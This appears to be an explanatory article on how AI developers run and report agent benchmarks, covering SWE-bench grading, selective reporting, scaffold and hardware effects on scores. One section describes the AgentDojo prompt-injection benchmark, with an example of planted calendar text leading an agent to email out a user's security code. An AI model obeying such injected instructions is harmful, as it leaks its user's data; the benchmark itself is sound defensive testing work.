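# How AI developers choose and report the results of agent evaluations

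## What is an agent evaluation, and what does the developer choose?

An agent evaluation is a test of an AI agent, a language model that completes tasks in steps using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The tester gives the agent a fixed set of tasks (a benchmark), lets it work, and applies a grading rule to the outcome. The score is usually a percentage. Companies that build agents, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run many of these tests themselves and publish the scores when they release a model. Some scores measure ability, such as the share of software bugs the agent fixed, and others measure safety, such as the share of attacks that got the agent to act against its user.

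Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a success criterion, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, while the outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The transcript and outcome can differ. For example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. The grader is the logic that scores the trial. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. A language model alone only produces text and cannot open a file or run a command, so an agent's score always measures the model and scaffold together.

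### A coding task, from bug report to score

SWE-bench is a benchmark of software repair. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) for 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults. They kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem, or "issue", and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

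A smaller set became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for vague issues and unfair tests. Three people checked each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

One task that passed the screening concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it reads a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and a copy of the whole repository from before the repair. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the agent does not see the human repair or the tests that came with it. In a typical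 run, the agent searches for the function, opens the file, reproduces the crash, edits a few lines and stops.

The grading program then applies the agent's edits, as a patch, to the code and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests check the repair. In this task, `kernS` must return the right formula for the input that used to crash it. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the repair and must still pass, which shows that the agent has not broken something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. An agent that resolves 400 of the 500 tasks has a success rate of 80%, and each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

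SWE-bench Verified is no longer a leading benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. In September 2026, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared model announcements, which featured newer benchmarks such as DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. However, SWE-bench Verified is still the best documented example of how a coding score is produced.

### A prompt-injection test, from attack to rate

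In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this threat. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with dummy data and working tools. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on it.

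Every security test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise a day's appointments, and the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code from the user's inbox. The tester plants the attacker's text in something the agent has to read for the user's task, such as an appointment's description. When the agent calls the calendar tool, the tool returns the planted text along with the genuine entries. The agent may ignore the planted text, or search the inbox and send the code.

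Two short programs then inspect the simulated workspace. One checks whether the agent answered the user correctly, and the other checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed programs over a language model as grader because injected text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model grader.

The benchmark crosses every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking 16 and 9, so the number of tests is

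40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629.

If the attacker succeeds in 63 of them, the attack success rate is 10%. Debenedetti and colleagues also report the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks it. This second number matters because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, and a weak model may obey an injected instruction but fail to carry it out.

### The choices on the way to a published number

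Both walk-throughs skipped over a good deal. Somebody had to decide which model to load, when to stop it and what to do with a trial that crashed. When a developer publishes a self-reported result, it has made most of these decisions itself. They come up in roughly this order:

1. Model version. A product name can cover several successive models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, note that providers silently re-point such names, so that a score without a run date may belong to either an older or a newer model.
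2. Safeguards. Developers can surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests or detect injected instructions, and can run a test with the filters on or off.
3. Scaffold. It fixes the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the tools, and what the agent keeps in view when its record grows too long. The scaffold SWE-Agent, for instance, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time.
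4. Budget. The tester caps the steps, the time and the tokens, which are the units of text that a model reads and writes.
5. Number of tries. The agent may get one attempt at each task, or several, and the tester may then average them or submit only the best.
6. Tasks. The developer can run a whole benchmark or part of it. SWE-bench alone comes in a full version, a "Lite" version of 300 tasks, and Verified.
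7. Grader. Tests, a second language model or a person may do the grading, with more or less tolerance. On one benchmark, Anthropic found a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits.
8. Attack set. In a security test, somebody selects the attacks and decides whether the attacker may revise one that has failed.
9. Runs kept. Some trials crash for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. If an agent solves 400 of 500 tasks and 20 other trials crash, its success rate is 80% with the crashes counted as failures and 83.3% with them left out. The code may settle this without anyone noticing: an audit of 50 software repositories in *Rollout Cards* (2026) turned up seven patterns of silently dropped data, one of which was to compute a rate over the surviving runs only.
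10. Results printed. From everything it has measured, the developer picks what goes into the headline table, what goes into the system card (the document that reports a model's tests at release), and what goes nowhere.

Every developer has to make these choices, and many of the choices have ordinary reasons. Running a large agent benchmark in full can cost thousands of dollars per model, so a small team may sensibly run part of it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call running a subset "rational" and say the problem is hiding it.

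### Selective reporting and its boundaries

Selective reporting means publishing some results or conditions and not others, so that readers see an unrepresentative part of what the developer measured or could have measured. Medical researchers have studied it closely in clinical trials. *Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting* (Page and Higgins, 2016) distinguishes two forms. In the first, trialists omit an outcome they measured, or report only part of it, because of how it turned out. In the second, they measure or analyse the same thing in several ways and report the most favourable result.

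Both forms apply to agents too. A developer does the first by running five benchmarks and publishing only the four flattering results, and the second by running one benchmark with three scaffolds and publishing the best score as though it were the only one. Developers can also select among models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few companies test several variants privately and submit only the one they preferred. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) formally describes the score published after such selection as the maximum of a hidden family of scores rather than a single draw.

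The highest score among several variants tends to exceed that variant's true success rate, even when the variants are equally good. If five variants each have an 80% chance of solving any of 500 tasks, and every attempt is independent, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The best of the five will on average score about 2 points above 80%. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes this gap smaller.

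The definition is based on what readers get to see and assumes no motive. A result may be missing for lack of space, money or time. In their review of clinical trial evidence, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) caution that a mismatch between the planned and published outcomes does not establish bias by itself. Judging bias also requires knowing when the change was made, how the researchers justified it, whether they disclosed it, and how it relates to the results.

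Selective reporting differs from fabrication, which the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) defines as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", because the agent did achieve the reported score under some set of conditions. It is harder to separate from falsification, which under the same rules includes omitting data in a way that leaves the research record inaccurate. A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, and proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The rules cover research supported by the US Public Health Service and do not bind AI developers as such, but they show that omission can, at the extreme, amount to misrepresentation.

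Contamination, or training on the test data, is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. SWE-bench draws on public code, which many companies use for training, and each of the leading models that OpenAI probed could recite details of some tasks or their solutions. A developer can report every test condition and still have a contaminated score. Two scores from an uncontaminated model may also differ simply because the testers used different scaffolds.

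Faults in the benchmark are a fourth category. One task in the original SWE-bench was to fix a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test accepted only solutions that issued a warning with specific wording, which did not appear in the report the agent received. Such a fault can make any developer's agent fail a task, however openly the developer reports its results. A developer who finds one must again choose whether to drop the task, correct it or leave it in.

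### Disclosed, footnoted and undisclosed choices

The maintainers of SWE-bench fully disclose the scaffold they use to compare language models. They test every model with the same minimal scaffold, whose only tool is a command line. They publish its configuration, number its versions, and warn that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable. Readers can see the setup and rerun it, even if they think it is too simple for a strong agent.

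Other choices appear only in footnotes. In its 2024 announcement of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stated in the main text that GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks with the best open-source scaffold. In separate footnotes, it gave the exact model version and explained that it had run each scaffold once, with default or near-default settings, so the results might differ from those on the official leaderboard. Careful readers can use these details, but someone who sees the percentage in a chart or a competitor's table will probably not learn that it came from a single run.

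If a report doesn't disclose a choice, even a careful reader can't tell how to interpret the score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding that two reports' SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The testers had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. The two researchers spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which score to cite, though they thought each report was reasonable in its own terms.

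If a developer discloses that its reported score is the best of ten runs, readers can allow for that, but the score still doesn't represent the agent's typical performance.

### Why the incentive points in two directions

The choices that favour the developer depend on what the evaluation measures. A high score on a test of useful ability helps to sell the agent, so the developer benefits from a well-tuned scaffold, a generous budget, several tries and a lenient grader. On a test of attack success, a low score is reassuring, so the developer benefits from weak or outdated attacks, few attempts for the attacker and having every safeguard switched on. A low score is also reassuring on a test of dangerous capability, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and there the developer benefits from a poor scaffold and a small budget. Testers call the effort they put into drawing out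 a model's best performance "elicitation". Developers have a commercial reason to make that effort on tests of useful ability, but little commercial reason to make it on tests of dangerous capability.

Medicine has a similar asymmetry. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, selective reporting particularly affects information about the harms of drugs. It cites an analysis of 192 drug trials in which only 46% of the publications stated how often patients stopped treatment because of specific toxic effects.

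Developers sometimes use the same score both to sell a model and to assess its risks. SWE-bench Verified scores helped sell coding agents, but OpenAI had produced the benchmark as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking severe risks. Under that framework, the ability to do software work unaided counted towards a "Medium" rating for autonomy. OpenAI said it was worried that the original benchmark underestimated models' abilities because some of its tasks were impossible. A buyer would have found an underestimated model better than expected, but anyone relying on the score as a warning would have been falsely reassured.

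## How much does the scaffold change the score?

In recent coding tests, replacing one well-made scaffold with another for the same model usually changes the success rate by a few percentage points, about as much as rerunning the same agent does. In some cases the change is 30 points or more. Most of the large effects come from scaffolds that discard something the model needs, do not fit how the model learned to act, or do part of the task themselves.

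### What a scaffold does at each step

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures that run in a loop. Let s_t be the state of the task at step t, which includes the history so far, the files and the remaining budget. Procedure C selects what the model will see, U carries out the action that the model chooses, and T decides when to stop. While T(s_t) = 0, the scaffold repeats

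c_t = C(s_t), a_t ~ π_m(· | c_t), (o_t, s_{t+1}) ~ U(s_t, a_t).

Here c_t is the text given to the model, π_m is the model's distribution over possible replies, a_t is the action it takes and o_t is the result it gets back. The model appears only in the middle expression, so the same model can succeed or fail depending on C, U and T.

**The prompt.** C starts with standing instructions and descriptions of the tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that these take up 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, the command-line scaffold that the SWE-bench maintainers use to compare models. Instructions can keep a weak model from stopping too early. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold whose parts they could switch on and off separately.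 When they told Nemotron-3 30B, the weakest of their four models, to keep a written plan and gave it a tool for doing so, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without the plan, 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited a file. The two strongest models did slightly worse with a plan, but their runs cost about 30% less.

**The tools.** U can only carry out actions that it recognises. In one test, Fan and colleagues removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving only a plain command line. Nemotron-3 30B's score fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, largely because it kept calling tools it had learned in training, which were no longer available. Nemotron-3 550B's score rose from 65.8% to 69.4%, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command. Small technical differences matter too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds gave the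 agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed.

**Context trimming.** A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the history of a long task may exceed it. The scaffold can then end the run, or it can drop, shorten or summarise old material. With a window of 32,000 tokens and no trimming, Nemotron-3 550B solved 6.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Four trimming methods raised that to between 51% and 58%, because the runs no longer ended when the window was full.

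**Retries.** Providers and scaffolds cap the length of a single reply, and a model that reasons at length may hit the cap mid-sentence. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In Liu and Han's tests of the model Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode trials ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed. Only one Claude Code trial ended that way.

**Stopping.** The stopping rule, T, ends the run when the agent submits an answer, reaches a limit or appears stuck. Fan and colleagues' scaffold reminds the model to change approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Ending a run early often lowers the score less than one might expect. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 hard tasks overflowed the context window in mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't trim the context, but the model also failed most of these tasks in the other two scaffolds.

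Some scaffolds also make several attempts at a task and choose among them, which raises the score for a different reason.

### Experiments that vary one scaffold

SWE-agent showed in 2024 that the interface affects the score. It gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands designed for a language model, including an editor that rejects code with syntax errors. The model solved 18% of SWE-bench Lite with these commands and 11% with an ordinary Linux shell. Nemotron-3 550B did better with a plain command line, which suggests that stronger models need such help less.

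Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, studied what happens when the context window is too small for the task. Two versions of one scaffold ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The control version showed the model the entire conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted. The other version began to shorten old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the four newest results whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones. In one run, for example, it cut a result of 26,684 characters to 512. Lewis repeated the comparison with three window sizes:

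| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened results |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

In the smallest context window, the model solved 34 tasks only with shortening and 5 only without it. Three other models also improved, one of them from 22 solved tasks to 53. The advantage disappeared when the window had ample room. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and other trimming methods. On SWE-bench Verified, the average benefit of trimming fell from 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window to 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window.

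Lewis's experiment does not isolate the effect of the shortening, because the treated version also detected repeated failures, told the model to try something else, and corrected some faulty commands. It also took about twice as many steps, because it kept working after the control had filled its context window. That window, 20,480 tokens, is far smaller than developers now use in their own tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, reports tests with a window of 1 million tokens. The result therefore applies mainly to small local models and to tasks long enough to fill a large window.

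### Experiments that swap whole scaffolds

Developers usually choose between complete scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each of the six combinations attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. Qwen solved 48% in Goose and 50% in each of the other two scaffolds, while MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 95% confidence interval for the largest gap runs from zero to 18 percentage points, and the intervals for the other differences include zero. Each task is worth 2 points, and in four of the six combinations the paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved tasks than its success rates imply. The differences between scaffolds are therefore close to the limit of what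 the study could measure.

The differences in token use were much larger. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The agents took similar numbers of turns, so the gap came from the number of tokens per turn. However, the published figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is very little for a scaffold that has to send its instructions and the history to the model every turn. Vats and Golev list differences in how the scaffolds count tokens among the likely causes, and these may account for much of the gap.

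The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to give up when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns held for both models, so two scaffolds with the same success rate can still cause different problems for users.

A single run cannot show whether a gap of a few points comes from the scaffold or from chance. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On about 445 other tasks, eight of the twelve score differences between two scaffolds on the same model were within 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and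 mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, even though their instructions differ twentyfold in length.

A single run can mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

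Liu and Han did find some real effects, but these depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, probably in part because of the cut-off replies, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Costs also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. mini-SWE-agent, which has the shortest instructions, was not always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it used the most tokens because the agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

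Other coding experiments had mostly similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. But one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tests agents on chains of successive requests, tried three alternatives to mini-SWE-agent on 58 chains. None raised any model's score. The changes ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands to a loss of 29.3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

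The choice of scaffold changes scores more on office-style work. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and collecting documents, and gave partial credit for partly finished work. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination once, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise, but chance can hardly explain a gap of 39 points over 274 tasks.

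### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also raise the score by making the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026). The agent must download trade records page by page from a faulty data service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5, and a simple program without a language model scored 96.8.

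There were two causes. The scaffold itself repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The grader also checked the form of the submission and the accompanying report without comparing the records with the correct answer. A set of invented records earned 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the grader, separately and together, and tested seven models on one of the tasks. In the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical, correct data, so a better grader could not separate their scores. When the models had to do the work themselves and the grader checked the records, four still scored 1.000, but GPT-4o scored 0.400 and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. The scaffold accounted for Llama's drop from a perfect score to zero. Some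 of the low scores came from models failing to write out and submit the data, so they do not measure only how well a model handles faults.

### ARC-AGI-3 and Nvidia's AVO

The gaps have been even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that give the player no rules or goals. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number first-time human players needed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA then reported 100% for the same model running in NVIDIA's Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) system, which completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

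NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up code for its graphics chips. The system adds a memory that keeps earlier results and reasoning when the context window is full, and a supervisor that detects when progress stalls and suggests other strategies. For ARC-AGI-3, the engineers connected it to the games through an interface that supplied each screen as a 64-by-64 grid of text and listed the available actions without explaining them.

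The announcement's subtitle says the system raised the model's score from 30% to 100%, but the announcement also says that the two numbers do not directly measure AVO's contribution. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's test of the model on a semi-private set of games with a different reasoning setting, whereas AVO played the public games. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so easier games probably don't explain the gap. However, anyone can study the public games while developing a scaffold. Another system, VISTA, also completed all 183 levels with Claude Opus 5, using 7,542 actions compared with AVO's 6,624. AVO's particular memory and supervisor were therefore evidently not essential for finishing the games. NVIDIA would have to run AVO on the same games with and without them to find out what they add.

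OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) provides a closer comparison. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries, a method called compaction. On the same public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth.

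ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later confirmed that such settings can greatly change the score. It reports results on the semi-private games for two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting history. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At high effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The summary compares 62.7% with 99.9%, although those scores come from different effort levels. The maximum-effort runs cost about $26,000 with the Standard scaffold and $17,000 with the Provider Adapter.

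### Does the effect shrink as scores rise?

If an agent already solves 95% of the tasks, no scaffold can add more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in Liu and Han's three scaffolds on 391 tasks, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise the score. On ARC-AGI-3, however, GPT-6 Astra scored near the maximum in one scaffold and far below it in the other, so a benchmark can look unsolved simply because the usual scaffold holds the models back.

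It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds when they still have room to improve. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76 across ten models). The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied only from 66.5 to 73.1 depending on the scaffold, well below the maximum score. But the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9.1 percentage points.

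*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Before the runs, Starace registered the prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but found the opposite. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from scaffolds that divide the work into planning and acting. Models from other companies did not show the same advantage from the multi-agent scaffold, so the model's family mattered more than its general ability.

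The model's training may explain part of this. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) for coding, mostly on recordings of agents working in OpenHands. Each did worse in at least one scaffold outside its training. The base models varied less, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the models depend on particular conventions. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on a variety of tools and formats to avoid this, and reports that its performance carries over well between scaffolds.

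### Custom scaffolds or a common one?

One argument for custom scaffolds is that people who pay for Claude Code or Codex get the developer's scaffold along with the model, so a test in another scaffold may not reflect how that product performs. Another is that developers train models to work under particular conditions. OpenAI argues that evaluators should retain reasoning and use compaction because its models are trained with these features and use them in ChatGPT and Codex.

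A common scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5 scores 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI. These are separate submissions and may differ in other ways, but a reader who compared one of them with a rival model in another scaffold could easily credit the model with a gain that came from something else. A fixed scaffold also stops developers from trying several and publishing the best result. The SWE-bench maintainers use mini-SWE-agent as the fixed scaffold in their "bash-only" comparison, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, uses one called Terminus-2 in the same way.

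A minimal common scaffold seems to lower strong models' coding scores very little. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in each run in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the others. The results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also support this.

The main objection to using the same scaffold for every model is that it can favour some models over others. A scaffold without file-editing tools suits a model that is good at using the command line, and a scaffold that discards reasoning disadvantages a model trained to rely on it. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed across four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another. With only 15 tasks per combination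 of model and scaffold, the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence about those models, but it illustrates how the choice of scaffold could affect a ranking.

The adapter, which is the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, can also make comparisons between scaffolds unfair. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) uses a standard adapter interface so that the benchmark's own software prepares the task and collects the edits in the same way for every scaffold. Liu and Han cite a result from that project in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A scaffold may therefore do poorly in a comparison only because its adapter is poor.

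The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, on which customisation is legitimate. He rules out scaffolds made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two settings fit that description. AVO is harder to classify because NVIDIA developed the agent for other work but borrowed parts of its game interface from VISTA, a system for ARC-AGI-3.

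ARC Prize now reports separately labeled results from the Standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter. The Standard score compares models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Liu and Han recommend that anyone who reports a difference between scaffolds also repeat a run with nothing changed. Their tests would have detected a true difference of 13 points on 45 tasks only about half the time.

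## How do time limits, hardware, reasoning effort and internet access change the score?

An agent runs programs on a computer, so its score depends partly on that computer and on how long the tester lets it work. In one experiment, lifting all limits on memory and processors raised a model's success rate by 6 percentage points, with the same scaffold and tasks. The tester also decides how much the model reasons and whether it can use the internet. More reasoning usually raises a score, but on one coding benchmark it lowered the score of Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026.

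### How a limit ends a run

Testers usually run each task in a container, an isolated environment with a fixed share of a machine's memory and processors. The software that manages containers reserves some memory for the task and enforces a hard limit on how much the task can use. If the programs in the container exceed that limit, even briefly, the software kills the container and the run ends.

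Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, `bn-fit-modify`, that asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that take the second approach, and a generous limit removes that advantage.

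A slow processor can make an agent miss the time limit, even though it doesn't stop the run itself. GodelNumbering, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, describes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to train an image-recognition network with one processor core and 2GB of memory. The agent spends most of the time waiting for the training to finish, so a faster machine helps weaker models succeed. Agents can also waste time by misjudging the machine, for example by splitting a build into 12 parallel jobs on a single core, which makes the build take longer.

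The time limit also covers the wait for the model's replies, which depends on how busy the provider's servers are. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured the effect. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which outside testers cannot easily do. Some testers remove the time limit, as Anthropic did with the six-hour limit on the benchmark ProgramBench.

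### Anthropic's experiment on infrastructure noise

Anthropic began its study because its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that amount for each container and killed any container that exceeded it, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it temporarily.

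The engineers then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit at all. They kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same. The main results were:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3x | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

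Extra resources made the test more reliable up to about 3x and easier beyond that. Between 1x and 3x, the error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, the error rate fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory or processing power, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

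Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for its other models, though its size varied. It also tested different amounts of memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which is expected because these tasks need fewer resources.

For comparison, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The largest hardware effect is also about 6 points. Testers can average out random variation by repeating the run, but not the advantage of a larger machine, which is the same in every run.

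Anthropic recommends that benchmarks separately specify the resources reserved for each task and the hard limit on what the task can use, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the reserved amount met that condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until testers document and match their settings.

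### What Terminal-Bench changed

The benchmark's maintainers had already treated time limits as part of the test. In 2025 they removed the agent OB-1 from the leaderboard until its developers resubmitted results with the correct limits. OB-1 then ranked first again (Terminal-Bench, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, 2025), so the wrong limits did not explain its lead.

Some of the official limits were too tight. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, released in May. Eight of the 28 had provided too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Claude Code's score with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%, the largest gain among the agents compared, though some of the changes fixed faulty instructions and outdated downloads instead of limits.

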